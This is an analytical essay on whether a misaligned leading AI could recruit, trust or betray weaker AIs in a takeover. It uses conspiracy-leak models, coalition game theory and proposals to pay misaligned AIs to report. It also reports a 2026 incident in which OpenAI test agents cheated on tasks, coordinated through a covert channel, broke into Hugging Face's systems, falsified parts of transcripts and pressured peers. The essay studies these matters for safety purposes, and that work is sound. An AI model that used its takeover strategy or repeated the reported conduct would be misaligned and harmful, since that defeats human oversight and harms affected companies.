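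One critic replied that developers may use similar algorithms but train their systems on different data for different tasks, and that alignment may depend on this later training. The critic added that people are built much alike and still often fail to coordinate. Hubinger answered that once a system is general enough, adapting it to a task mostly determines which task it does and doesn't change its goals. Others in the discussion compared AIs to Second World War fighter planes, which differed in ways that mattered to pilots but had much the same design. But the Manhattan Project developed two quite different atomic bombs at the same time, and both worked.

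As of late 2026, part of Hubinger's prediction has come true, since most companies buy access to a model instead of training one. But several developers still train their own, so the leading AI's prospects would depend on how similar those models are.

### How alike are today's models?

Models from different companies make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random guessing. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when the models came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports the same trend. If this trend has continued, today's leading models are less independent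 than the ones in these tests.

Kim and colleagues also ran a hiring simulation that resembles the leader's problem. Each of 20 firms used a randomly chosen language model to rank job applicants, then interviewed only the top quarter. If the firms had decided independently, only 0.3% of applicants would have got no interviews. In the simulation, about 20% got none. Some of this agreement is reasonable, because some applicants are less suitable than others.

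A shared cause that settled all the firms' choices for about 26% of applicants would produce the same result. If AIs' choices were linked to the same degree, five AIs that each had a 30% chance of reporting the leader would all keep silent 31% of the time, compared with 17% if they decided independently. This is only a rough guide, since rejecting a job applicant is very different from keeping a secret.

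Models' forecasts are even more alike. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions and finds an average correlation of 0.77, where 1 means the errors always rose and fell together. The correlation among human forecasters is usually between 0.1 and 0.3. Part of the correlation comes from the questions, because an event that nobody expected makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction.

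Models agree less about what to do. *DelegationBench* (2026) tested whether ten models would act on their own or ask first. Their agreement was 0.64, where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026), raising the stakes of a game changed how often models cooperated. Differences in how each model responded to the stakes explained three times as much of the variation as the effect the models shared.

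The company that made a model is an imperfect guide to how similar it is to others. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) reports that most pairs of models lean the same way on matters of opinion and that models from the same family are the most alike. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) argues that counting companies may overstate how diverse a group of models is. But some claims of similarity were overstated too. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) re-examined a finding that models give nearly the same answers to open-ended prompts. The original test would have counted 20–32% of pairs of answers as the same even when they expressed different ideas.

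AIs' choices about whether to keep a secret seem likely to be correlated but not identical. But none of these tests offered a model anything in return for keeping it.

### A model of human conspiracies

A secret also becomes riskier the longer it has to last. If each of five AIs has a 1% chance of exposing the plan every month, the chance of exposure is 5% after one month and 45% after a year.

Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, applied this idea to people, in order to test whether, for example, NASA could have faked the moon landings and kept it secret. The model assumes that one leak from any conspirator exposes everything. If *N* people each have a chance *p* of leaking in a given year, the chance of at least one leak that year is

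φ = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

Grimes treats φ as a steady yearly rate, so that the chance of exposure after *t* years is

L = 1 − e^(−tφ)

where *e* is about 2.718. To estimate *p*, Grimes took three real conspiracies and assumed that the chance of exposure had reached 50% by the time each one came out.

| Conspiracy | Most people who could have known | Years until exposure | Estimated yearly leaks per million people |
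|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, an internet surveillance programme at the US National Security Agency (NSA) | 30,000 | 6 | 4.09 |
| The Tuskegee study, in which US government doctors left men with syphilis untreated | 6,700 | 25 | 4.20 |
| Unsound forensic evidence from the FBI's laboratory | 500 | 6 | 245 |

Grimes then used the lowest of the three rates, so that the estimates would favor the conspirators. At that rate, a secret that needs constant upkeep can involve at most 2,531 people to keep its chance of exposure below 5% over five years. Over a century, the limit is 125 people. Grimes assumed that a moon-landing hoax would have involved all 411,000 people who worked for NASA in 1965. With that many people, it would have had a 95% chance of exposure within 3.7 years.

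Readers found a mathematical error within days. If conspirators died or left, the equations allowed the total chance of exposure to fall over time, even though an exposed secret cannot become secret again. On the journal's website, nmrqip (2016), in *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section*, compared this to dead patients coming back to life. Grimes (2016), in *Correction*, replaced the equations. The main results did not change because they assumed a constant number of conspirators.

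The formula's result also depends on the unit of time. Since φ cannot exceed 1 a year, even a conspiracy of everyone on Earth would take about three years to reach a 95% chance of exposure. The 2016 paper estimated that a supposed plot by 714,000 drug company employees would last 3.17 years. *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* (Grimes, 2021) used a weekly rate instead and estimated 45 weeks for a plot by about 887,000 such employees. With only a handful of conspirators, the unit makes almost no difference.

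The estimated leak rates are a bigger problem. Robbins (2017), in *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up*, objects that Grimes had only three cases and guessed how many people knew about each. For PRISM, Grimes used the NSA's entire staff. If only 300 of them knew, the estimated leak rate would be 100 times higher. Grimes acknowledged this and deliberately chose high headcounts to get a low rate.

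Other problems make the estimated rate too high. All three conspiracies became public, and nobody can count the ones that stayed secret. Hagen also argues that the Tuskegee doctors deceived the men from the beginning, so that conspiracy lasted 40 years. Grimes counted only the years after penicillin became an effective treatment. Using 40 years would cut the rate by more than a third.

Hagen also disputes that a single leak is enough to expose a conspiracy. An AT&T technician and two NSA employees disclosed parts of the agency's surveillance before Edward Snowden did, with little effect, but Snowden had proof. An AI that reported the leader's offer without any record might have as little effect. Hagen accepts that, all else being equal, a larger conspiracy is more likely to be exposed.

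### Why the human numbers don't apply to AI

Grimes's rates don't give a sensible estimate of a leader's risk. With five allies, the lowest rate would imply a 0.002% chance of exposure in a year, and the highest 0.12%. But Grimes divided a few leaks among thousands of employees, many of whom probably knew nothing, whereas the leader's allies would all know about the plan. The rates also don't count people who heard an offer and refused it.

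AIs may also leave much more evidence than people do. Developers can store every message a model sends and much of its written reasoning, so the plan could come out even if every ally stayed loyal. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents coordinated an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. Outside investigators could draw on more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), though agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts. With such records, the risk depends partly on how much the AIs write to one another. Two allies that exchange thousands of messages could be more dangerous to the leader than ten that exchange one each. Developers can also search old records again with a better monitor, so a message that nobody noticed at first could expose the plan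 months later.

People can also question an AI in ways they couldn't question a human suspect. If a developer saved the state of a copy just after it received the offer, it can restore that copy and question it repeatedly, and the copy won't remember the earlier attempts. If the copy has a 1% chance of admitting the offer each time, 300 independent attempts give a 95% chance of at least one admission. But a copy firmly set on denying the offer might deny it all 300 times. An innocent model might also invent an offer once in a hundred attempts, so investigators would need other evidence, such as a matching message in the logs.

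It is also unclear what *N* should count. A human conspirator is one person, but an AI ally might be one copy of a model or ten thousand. Idowu and colleagues point out that agents can be copied or slightly modified very easily, which makes it hard to say where one agent ends and another begins. If ten thousand copies always made the same choice, they would add no more risk than a single copy. If each copy decided independently and had a one in ten thousand chance of reporting the plan, the chance that at least one reported it would be 63%.

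## Why would weaker AIs join, and who might betray whom?

An AI that hears the leader's offer can join, refuse and stay silent, or tell humans. If it joins, it takes part in a plan that may fail, in return for a promise that no court will enforce. An AI that cares only about how much it ends up with does better to join if

chance of success × promised share × chance that the leader pays > outside option

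The outside option is the best the AI can get by refusing, such as a reward from humans for reporting the plan.

Suppose the plan has a 34% chance of success, the best figure in the earlier example, where the leader has four allies. The leader promises a weaker AI a fifth of the prize, and the weaker AI thinks there is a 50% chance that the leader will keep its promise. Joining is then worth 0.34 × 0.20 × 0.50 = 0.034, or 3.4% of the prize. If the weaker AI fully trusted an offer from humans, it would prefer that offer if it was worth more than 3.4%. If it thought humans had only an 80% chance of keeping their promise, they would have to offer more than 4.25%.

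The ally may also suspect that its developer invented the offer as a test. If it thinks there is a 50% chance of that, joining is worth only 1.7%.

The ally could find another weakness in this promise with simple arithmetic. If the leader promises each of its four allies a fifth of the prize, it keeps a fifth for itself. With a 34% chance of winning, it can expect 6.8% of the prize, compared with 10% if it acted alone and kept everything it won. The offer therefore makes sense for the leader only if it expects to break some of its promises. If it honors half of them on average, it can expect about 20% of the prize.

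With one ally, the plan has a 22.5% chance of success, and the leader could honestly promise that ally up to 55% of the gains and still do better than it would alone. The leader can make more believable promises in a small conspiracy than in a large one.

### What the ally wants

Few AIs would value every additional share of the universe equally. For example, an AI that values resources in proportion to the square root of its share would prefer a guaranteed 0.6% of the universe to the leader's offer of a 17% chance of receiving a fifth.

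Other AIs may have goals that they can satisfy completely. *Let's compensate misaligned AIs that help us prevent AI takeover* suggests that some might want nothing more once they had a trillion dollars. Such an AI would care only about its chance of being paid. The leader is more likely to keep a promise that costs it little, but even if it always paid, the ally would have only a 34% chance of getting what it wants. Humans could win the ally over with the same modest payment if it thought they were more than 34% likely to pay.

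An AI may also care who wins, apart from any payment. The compensation proposal includes this in a fuller condition, under which the AI sides with humans if

C × W > (T − C) × d + R × (1 − W)

Here *C* is the value of the payment humans offer, *W* is the chance that humans win if the AI works against them, and *d* is how much the AI's cooperation would add to that chance. *T* is what an AI takeover would be worth to the AI without any payment, and *R* is the payment it expects from the other AIs.

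In the example, *W* is 66% and *R* is 10% of the prize, equivalent to a 50% chance of receiving a fifth of it. If the AI doesn't care who wins (*T* = 0) and its report would certainly stop the plan (*d* = 34%), humans must again offer more than 3.4% of the prize. If its cooperation would add only 5 percentage points to their chance of winning, they must offer more than 4.8%, because they might lose even with its help. If its report would certainly stop the plan but its goals overlap with the leader's, so that it values the leader's victory at 5% of the prize even without payment, they must offer more than 5.1%. The proposal therefore recommends that developers vary early training between generations of AI, so that any two misaligned generations are less likely to want the same things.

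### Can humans outbid the leader?

The most detailed plan for making such offers comes from Redwood Research. A developer would donate money to a foundation, earmarked for one AI's interests. Because the AI can't sign contracts, human trustees would represent it and decide with it how to spend the money on anything legal and harmless. Most of the money would stay in escrow until people had tools good enough to check whether the AI had kept the agreement. In return, the AI would show how it is misaligned, stop sabotaging safety work and reveal any signals it uses to collude with other AIs. Revealing those signals would be the biggest threat to a leading AI that wanted monitors to stay silent.

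Redwood Research is discussing early misaligned AIs, which have poor alternatives to a deal with humans because they have at most about a 1% chance of gaining much control over the future, either themselves or through a successor. Humans can also bargain with these AIs before their successors can. Humans lose this advantage once a leading AI exists and has made weaker AIs an offer. An AI with almost no prospects of its own may then have a 34% chance of being on the winning side if it accepts.

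The compensation proposal reaches a similar conclusion. It predicts that an AI of roughly human ability would find humans easier to deal with than unknown future AIs. But two AIs well above human level that could take power together might well prefer each other, because they may be able to understand each other's decisions, communicate in secret and make promises that the other can check. A leader and a much weaker ally fall somewhere between these cases.

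Humans can offer a weaker AI much more than the leading AI can. *Let's compensate misaligned AIs* argues that in a bidding war for an AI's help, no side would offer more than the AI adds to its chance of winning. In the earlier example, a fourth ally raises the leader's overall chance from 33.5% to 34.1%, so an honest leader could offer it at most 1.7% of the gains. A report from the same AI would remove humans' 34% risk of losing everything, so they could offer it up to 34% of the future and be no worse off.

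The comparison changes if the AI already knows about the plan, because the leader would then give up almost anything to keep that AI quiet. This applies to a monitor that has found the evidence and to any AI that has just heard the leader's offer. Such an AI can ask for much more than the leader meant to give, which is another reason for a leader to approach very few AIs.

How much a weaker AI can demand also depends on how much humans and the leading AI compete for its support. Even if its choice would decide the outcome, they could bargain with each other and leave it out.

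AI safety researchers disagree about whether people would use this advantage. Optimists doubt that misaligned AIs would deal only with one another, since any faction could report all the others and collect a reward. Humans can negotiate openly, and they have courts and a habit of honouring contracts. An AI that lies and breaks the law to seize power gives its partners little reason to trust it, much as revolutionaries often turn on one another once they have destroyed the old rules. Offering a reward also doesn't require everyone's consent, because a few people with enough money could satisfy an AI with modest goals.

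Sceptics reply that humans are unlikely to promise an ambitious AI a large part of all future resources, or to be believed if they did. One sceptic puts the chance of humans making such a promise below 50%, even if it would prevent a takeover. A few individuals couldn't give AIs legal rights that later governments would be unlikely to reverse. Humans might also be unable to judge accusations between AIs much cleverer than themselves. An optimist answers that some evidence would be easy to understand, such as an AI trying to copy itself out of its data centre.

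The sceptics seem right about the largest offers, because no existing institution can promise 4% of the future. A developer could, however, set aside a few million dollars tomorrow. Human offers are therefore most useful against an alliance of AIs with modest goals and least useful against one whose members all want as much as possible. But a leader can't tell which kind of AI it is approaching, so a standing reward makes every approach more dangerous.

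Humans also have trouble making credible offers to AIs. Redwood Research points out that developers train models on invented facts, which gives an AI reason to doubt what it reads about deals. It suggests building a record of kept promises by paying immediately for improvements that people can verify at once. The compensation proposal is to pay tens of thousands of dollars or more when an AI admits that it is misaligned. Developers can't simply reward confessions in training, because aligned models would learn to confess too. Similarly, if rewards for reporting other AIs didn't require evidence, an AI could collect one by accusing an innocent system.

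### Would misaligned AIs side with each other?

*A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* argues that AIs might ally even if they can't read one another's code. It says that powerful groups that hate each other often still combine to exploit weaker ones, as rival colonial nations did, because the powerful communicate much more with one another than with their victims.

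The essay illustrates this with a member of a small tribe who tries to play two colonial powers against each other. He makes one of them a good offer: help against the other for a modest price. But the two powers meet far more often than either meets him, and each hints at his offer to gain an advantage in other negotiations, until both know about it. The side he wanted to betray then makes a better counter-offer, and the two powers divide his land, although nobody had planned to exclude him.

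This account is plausible for several superintelligences dealing with humans. It fits a leader and a much weaker ally less well, because the ally could be in the tribesman's position too. A leader that thinks faster and understands more than its ally will see more ways to word the bargain in its own favour. Today's developers also control many of the channels between their systems, so two AIs may find it harder to talk to each other than to the people who run them.

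A commenter on the essay instead expects AIs that partly share human values to gather around humanity, and selfish AIs to form an opposing coalition out of necessity, as Germany and Japan did in the Second World War. The commenter thinks Germany and Japan would almost certainly have fought each other next if they had won.

Others think the fighting would start before any victory. On this view, an AI that wants to turn the universe into paperclips can't share it with one that wants pencils, so each is as great a threat to the other as humans are. Suppose two AIs each have a 45% chance of ending up in control if both wait. If one attacks while the other waits, the attacker's chance is 60% and the victim's is 10%. If both attack, each has a 25% chance. Each AI does better by attacking, whatever the other does, even though both would have better odds if they both waited than if they both attacked.

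An AI that is improving slowly has the strongest reason to strike early, because each month leaves it further behind the leader. It could also report the leader to humans, which would remove a rival and earn it their trust. If one AI came close to winning, all the others would have reason to help humans stop it. People who expect this think a slow takeover would produce many visible failures and betrayals.

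This prediction depends mainly on two assumptions. The first is that the AIs can't share matter, which is true of the last scrap but not of most of it. A paperclip maker and a pencil maker that each expect a 45% chance of getting everything would both do slightly better with a guaranteed half, if something could guarantee it. The second is that humans wouldn't notice one AI attacking the other. Before a takeover, while the AIs are still hiding, an attack could expose them both, so the benefit of striking first is probably smaller than it would be after humans have lost. If so, the risk of betrayal is highest just after the takeover.

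### Why the leader might discard its allies

An ally can ruin the leader by reporting it before they win, but afterwards there may be nobody to report to, and the leader may prefer to keep the ally's share. The economists Daron Acemoglu, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin studied this temptation to betray allies among human rulers in *Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies* (2008). In their model, any group with more than half of the total power can expel everyone else. The survivors can then form a smaller group and expel others in the same way. Those who remain at the end divide the gains in proportion to their power.

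A key assumption is that nobody can commit to sparing their partners later. But everyone looks ahead, so nobody joins a group that would go on to expel them. A coalition is *self-enforcing* if it can win and no part of it would then gain by expelling the rest.

Suppose four AIs have powers of 3, 4, 5 and 10. The total is 22, so a winning group needs more than 11. The leader, with 10, can't win alone.

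| Winning group | Combined power | What its members would do next |
|---|---|---|
| The leader with one or two others | 13 to 19 | The leader has more than half of the group's power and expels its partners |
| All four | 22 | The three weaker AIs have 12 between them and expel the leader |
| The three weaker AIs | 12 | Nothing |

Any two of the three weaker AIs could expel the third, but the stronger of the two would then expel the other. The weaker one foresees this and refuses, so the three stay together. For example, 4 and 5 could remove 3, but 5 would then remove 4. So 3, 4 and 5 form the self-enforcing coalition, and the most powerful AI gets nothing because it can't win alone and is too strong for the others to trust.

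A leader is safer when its possible opponents are very unequal in power. *Power Consolidation* (Polborn and Polborn, 2025) gives an example of four players with powers of 20, 11, 7 and 3. The three weaker players have a combined power of 21, just enough to remove the strongest. But the second-strongest is more powerful than the two weakest combined and would expel them once the leader was gone, so they refuse to join. Nobody attacks, and the strongest player keeps 49% of the gains.

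A leader's strength frightens its partners, so it might gain by giving some up. Polborn and Polborn mention an extension of the model in which players destroy part of their own power so that others can trust them. In the example with powers of 3, 4, 5 and 10, a leader that cut its power to 4.9 would replace the AI with 5, because the AIs with 3 and 4 would each get a slightly larger share with the weaker partner. The leader would receive 41% of the gains instead of nothing. A human ruler can disband an army in public, but an AI that deleted its best model would have trouble showing that no copy remained.

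In the model, power is a single quantity that can be added together across AIs, which favours the weaker ones. If taking control required something only the leader could do, the other three could not exclude the leader.

The same arithmetic is alarming if humanity is the player with power 10, because the three weaker AIs would combine against humans, each expecting humans to discard it after use. Humans would then benefit greatly from being able to make a trustworthy promise. If they could commit to giving the AI with power 3 slightly more than the 25% it would get from the other AIs, the two together would have 13 and win, and humans would keep nearly 75%. An AI leader with power 10 could make the same bargain if a weaker AI believed its promise.

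### Joining a partner that will attack you

In reality the stronger side doesn't always win. Polborn and Polborn change the model so that an attacking group with power *a* defeats a defending group with power *d* with probability

aᵏ / (aᵏ + dᵏ)

where a larger *k* means that the stronger side wins more reliably. They limit the analysis to three players and find that coalitions can form even though the members know they will later fight one another.

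Suppose the leader has 45% of the power, a second AI has 35% and a third has 20%. If the stronger side always won, all three would stay at peace, because the weaker partner in any pair would be the next victim. If *k* is 2, the leader and the second AI can attack the third and win 94% of the time. The leader then attacks the second AI, which has a 38% chance of surviving. The second AI's chance of ending up with everything is 35.5%, slightly better than its 35% share in peace, so it joins even though it expects the leader to betray it. If *k* is 3, its chance falls to 31.5% and it refuses.

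A weak AI that knows the leader will betray it may still join if it has a decent chance in the later fight. A large capability lead makes that chance smaller, so the leader is most likely to find such allies among systems nearly as strong as itself.

Polborn and Polborn offer the Soviet leadership after Lenin as an example. Stalin first allied with Kamenev and Zinoviev against Trotsky, then with Bukharin, Rykov and Tomsky to expel Kamenev and Zinoviev. Trotsky stayed out of that second fight and was removed next. By 1930 Stalin had also removed Bukharin, Rykov and Tomsky. At least some of these people must have misjudged their chances.

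An older theory is more favourable to leaders. In 1956 the sociologist Theodore Caplow assumed that each member of a group of three wants to control as many of the others as possible, both inside a coalition and through it. *On Coalition Formation in Simple Games* (Shenoy, 1978) restates the theory mathematically. A few of Caplow's predictions apply to a leader A and two weaker AIs, B and C.

| Distribution of power | Coalitions Caplow expected |
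|---|---|
| A is strongest, B and C are equal, and together they outweigh A | B and C |
| A is stronger than B, B is stronger than C, and B and C together outweigh A | A and C, or B and C |
| A is exactly as strong as B and C together | A and B, or A and C |
| A outweighs B and C together | None, because A needs nobody |

The second row describes the AIs with 45%, 35% and 20%. B refuses to join A because it would be the junior partner, while in a coalition with C it would control both of the others. C would be junior in either coalition, so it is willing to join whichever asks. Caplow left open which it would choose. The weakest AI therefore always ends up on the winning side. In the model of Acemoglu and his colleagues, it refuses both partners for fear of elimination. The predictions differ because Caplow's junior partner expects to be dominated after winning, but to survive.

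People don't always look as far ahead as the 2008 model requires. In a laboratory version of the game with powers of 20, 35 and 45, the stable coalition of all three almost never made up more than half of the outcomes. About half of the weakest players accepted a two-person coalition that left them exposed. The stable coalition became more common as players learned with practice. In a thesis on Caplow's theory, Preston argued that the chance to form temporary coalitions leads competitive weak players to favour the strongest partner available, though they would gain more by joining other weak players against the strong. An AI with poor foresight might make the same mistake, and it would not have repeated games to learn from.

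### What could make the leader keep its promise?

A partner that can still do damage after victory is the simplest safeguard. Suppose the leader has promised an ally 20% and must decide whether to turn on it. If it pays, it keeps 80%. If it attacks and has a 30% chance of losing everything, it can expect 70%, so it pays. If the risk is only 10%, it can expect 90% and attacks. The promise holds as long as

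chance that betrayal ruins the leader > ally's share

So a small promise is easier to believe than a large one. An ally that wants only 5% is safe if betraying it carries more than a 5% risk.

How long a weaker ally remains a threat to the leader depends on what it contributes. The leader needs a monitor's silence only until the takeover, so a monitor has the least protection from betrayal. An ally whose position depends on human trust loses that advantage when humans lose control. An ally that runs on many chips and operates factories or weapons can still fight after the takeover, but the leader may learn to do those jobs itself. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, this kind of mutual dependence holds the alliance together.

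The leader could also reward the ally in instalments, to limit how much the ally could lose. If it handed over an instalment of 2% after each tenth of the work, then breaking its promise would deprive the ally of one instalment and the leader of all the remaining help. But the leader has little to hand over before a takeover. It could share ideas for better algorithms or let the ally use some stolen compute, and either could attract attention. The leader gets most of the prize at once, when humans lose control, and by then the ally has usually finished its work. Humans can use instalments much more easily because they already have money.

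Inspection might let each AI see whether the other intends to keep its word, but a weak ally would have as much trouble checking the leader as a weak monitor would. The leader could inspect the ally more easily. In a laboratory bargaining experiment, Galiani, Torrens and Yanguas found in *The Political Coase Theorem* that more ways to commit led to better outcomes overall, even when the players had unequal access to them. That is encouraging for deals in general, but here the ally could prove its loyalty more easily than the leader, which will have the greater temptation to cheat.

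Even an honest inspection shows only what the leader wants now. If its developer retrains it next month, or it changes itself while becoming more capable, the leader may no longer keep its promise.

The most ambitious solution is for the partners to build a new AI that enforces the deal, as they do at the end of the AI Futures story. In *A Common-Sense Case*, the builders all hand over their resources to a successor whose values are a weighted sum of their own. The paper acknowledges in a footnote that each builder could sabotage the project in its own favour. It notes that even humans manage to write treaties, and suggests that cryptography might prevent sabotage by letting the builders approve the new AI only if it has the values they agreed on.

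Near-equals could perhaps guard against sabotage by checking each other's work. But with a large capability lead, the leader would do most of the design, and the ally might not recognise a hidden flaw. Building an enforcer before the takeover would also require a great deal of compute, and the partners would have to do it while their developers were watching. If they waited until afterwards, the ally would have to trust the leader when it most needed protection.

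All four arrangements work better between systems of similar strength. A leader that is far ahead can offer more but has a harder time proving that it will keep its promises. Allies with no prospects of their own are the easiest to recruit, but the leader can also discard them most easily.

### Cortés and the Tlaxcalans

The Spanish conquest of Mexico is the best-known case of a small force with better technology winning by recruiting allies, whom it later dominated. *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (Kokotajlo, 2020) uses it as a model of how an AI might take power.

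Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. The Aztec capital, Tenochtitlán, had more than 200,000 inhabitants and ruled an empire of several million people. Cortés entered the city and took the emperor hostage, but in 1520 its people drove him out with heavy losses. He recovered in Tlaxcala, a state hostile to the Aztecs, and returned the next year with an army made up mostly of Tlaxcalans and other native allies.

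| Final assault, May 1521 | Cortés's side | Aztec side |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish soldiers | About 1,000 | None |
| Indigenous warriors | 80,000–200,000 | 80,000–300,000 |
| Boats | 13 | 400 |
| Cannons | 16 | None listed |

By these figures, the Spaniards made up about 1% of their side. Their weapons mattered, but they could not have taken the city without the Tlaxcalans and other allies. According to Kokotajlo, the Spanish later broke their treaties and took control of the whole region, including their allies' lands.

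Tlaxcala did gain something from the alliance, however, so its treatment was not a simple betrayal. It kept its own Indigenous council under Spanish rule and received privileges that most other towns lacked. But it got much less than an equal share, and it had to ask the stronger party to enforce the bargain. Its leaders spent decades petitioning the Spanish crown for rewards that they said Cortés had promised.

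Kokotajlo concludes that a force with a tiny share of the world's resources can sometimes conquer large parts of it if its technology and cunning are better than its opponents', even if not vastly better. He suggests that an AI might do the same by advising one human faction against another and end up in charge of both. He also notes that the conquistadors fought among themselves throughout. Cortés, for example, had to defeat a Spanish force sent to arrest him. AIs might therefore not need to be united either.

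Kokotajlo wrote as a non-historian and invited corrections. Critics argued that smallpox had wrecked the Aztec army and explained much of Cortés's success. Kokotajlo first added a caveat that such conquests happen in times of chaos, then withdrew it after reading three long histories. Historians also caution against treating the allies as Cortés's tools. Tlaxcala had been at war with the Aztecs long before he arrived, and its leaders could reasonably see the Spaniards as useful recruits in their own war. The wide ranges in the table show how uncertain the numbers are.

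The aftermath of the victory is the most instructive part for an AI leader. In 1521 the allied warriors outnumbered the Spaniards by at least 80 to 1 and might have expelled them. But they belonged to separate states with old quarrels and had no obvious reason to unite against a partner that still looked small. Over the following decades, the balance moved against them as more Spaniards crossed the Atlantic and epidemics killed much of the Indigenous population. The Tlaxcalans may have judged Cortés's strength correctly in 1521 but misjudged the bargain because they couldn't foresee how strong his side would become.

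An AI ally would have less excuse than the allies of the Spanish for failing to foresee a shift in power, since it knows that a leader can copy itself onto every chip it captures. It would also have less time to react, because a shift that took the Spanish decades might take an AI leader only as long as loading its own model onto its partners' machines.

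## Do today's AI agents join, refuse or report one another?

The argument for recruiting allies assumes that some AIs will join a plan that humans would forbid, that those that learn of it will stay silent, and that partners will stay loyal when their own goals conflict with the plan. In 2026, AI agents faced smaller versions of all these choices. None of these cases involved a capability-leading AI trying to take power, so each tests only part of the argument.

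### The attack on Hugging Face

The largest case is the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR investigated it with Redwood Research. OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into software and started tens of thousands of agents, meaning to keep them isolated from one another. Each had to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a program by exploiting one particular flaw. This was impossible for many of the programs. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another were among those 198.

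Agents that got stuck looked for ways to cheat, and some found an unapproved way to exchange messages. On the evening of 8 July, one of them posted a request for help. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had taken part in the attack.

Most of these agents had already obtained the right answer to their task by cheating. But they believed the automatic scorer would also check how they had got it, and they hoped to find out at Hugging Face how the scorer worked. The scorer made no such check, so the attack did not improve their scores.

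About 95% of the attacking agents were copies of one internal research model, and about 5% were copies of the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI describes the internal model as highly capable and comparable in scale to Sol, but that doesn't establish which was more capable. The incident is therefore good evidence of how near-identical agents treat one another, but poor evidence of how a weaker AI would treat a much stronger one.

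Training may explain some of the cooperation. OpenAI trains its models to share work with other agents on some tasks, and it believes this habit spread to agents that had no permission to communicate. Models from other developers may not have the same habit, but the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* reports that the UK AI Security Institute found copies of Anthropic's Mythos 5 coordinating across separate test runs.

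### Why did so many join?

The clearest evidence on willingness to join comes from 533 agents that had been using the message board for at least four hours when the attack began. Over 90% of them quickly joined in, though some may have done so only briefly. Many waited until the attack looked promising, an impression that human coup plotters also try to create. About 20% were taking part until one agent confirmed that the break-in worked, and then the share rose rapidly.

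METR had an AI model classify the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons, and the investigators didn't have time to check the classifications in detail.

| Reason for joining | Agents, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| To learn about the scorer or gain access to it | 97 |
| To find solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| To obtain shared infrastructure or passwords | 66 |
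| To explore an opportunity | 44 |
| To carry out an assignment or a share of the work | 25 |
| To help other agents or return a favour | 21 |

Nearly all of them expected to learn something useful for their own task. The benefit was also unusually easy to share, because a trick that fooled the scorer would work for every agent at once. Nobody had to divide it or trust a leader to hand over a share. A few agents traded favours. For example, one offered to run a helpful program for another if the other did the same. But such deals made up very little of the activity on the board. Control of the world is much harder to share than a trick, so the 90% figure is weak evidence of how many AIs would accept a leader's promise of a fifth of it.

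The agents often recognised that the attack went beyond what they were supposed to do. One reasoned that it should continue because its task was impossible and its peers were already taking part. OpenAI describes another that stopped because it thought it shouldn't harm a real company's systems. When a different agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, the agent that had stopped treated this as authorisation and carried on. If a hesitant AI will accept another agent's permission in place of a human's, a recruiter might not need to offer it anything.

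The test conditions also encouraged this behaviour, because OpenAI had left out many of the safeguards it uses in its products. It later found that the ordinary ChatGPT set-up could reduce how often its models compromised infrastructure on the same kind of task by a factor of more than 100. It is also training its models to distrust instructions from agents without the authority to give them. An AI that joins other agents in a test like this might refuse to do so in ordinary use.

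### Agents that gave up their own chances

Some agents went further and risked failing their own task to help the others. One agent took on much of the coordination, although OpenAI had given it no authority over the rest. While it was active, it sent about 10% of all assignments on the board. In a random sample of 30 agents, 9 had received work traceable to it.

This coordinator appointed recruiters, who looked for agents with little computing budget left and persuaded them to run experiments that might end their chances of passing. If an experiment failed, the agent that ran it would usually fail too, but the others would learn something about the scorer.

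Recruiters sometimes pressed hard. One agent promised to run such an experiment, then tried to delay it by two hours. A second agent told the first that it had no score left to lose, because it had already seen an answer it wasn't supposed to have, and that the result would help hundreds of others. The first agent's last recorded reasoning suggests that it went ahead. A third agent agreed to end its run early despite having a very large budget left, judging its own prospects "maybe already near zero".

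These choices fit the joining condition, in which an AI is easier to recruit when its outside option is poor. An agent that expects the scorer to reject it gives up little by helping. But self-interest doesn't explain everything the agents did. Some set up experiments whose results they would never see, and described this as altruistic. METR also didn't notice the free-riding that economists might expect, in which agents leave the shared work to others and pursue only their own tasks.

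This generosity had limits. The agent that first proposed one kind of experiment decided not to run its own version because it thought the risk to its task outweighed the likely benefit.

A leader would value allies that accept losses for the group. However, these agents gave up a test score, and the ones that benefited were mostly copies of the same model with the same problem. An AI with different goals would have less reason to sacrifice for the leader, particularly if it had to give up its only chance of getting what it wanted.

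### Refusals and vetoes

METR describes one agent that saw another agent was probably responsible for malicious activity and decided to stay away. OpenAI says that "some agents" walked away, and quotes two that called the activity clearly unethical or clearly hacking. Neither METR nor OpenAI says how many agents refused. At most about 50 of the 533 agents did not join, and some of those may have been busy with their own tasks.

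Others refused only part of the plan. One agent found that it could restart or delete Hugging Face's machines and chose not to, but it kept using stolen access. According to OpenAI, some agents took destructive action to stop a transfer of private data.

In another case, an agent asked the board whether it could email the owner of a private dataset to request access. A second agent vetoed this as social engineering (manipulating people to get past security), and the first agent obeyed. The second agent objected to misleading a person even though it had apparently helped attack a company's computers, by finding the Hugging Face passwords and the first way in.

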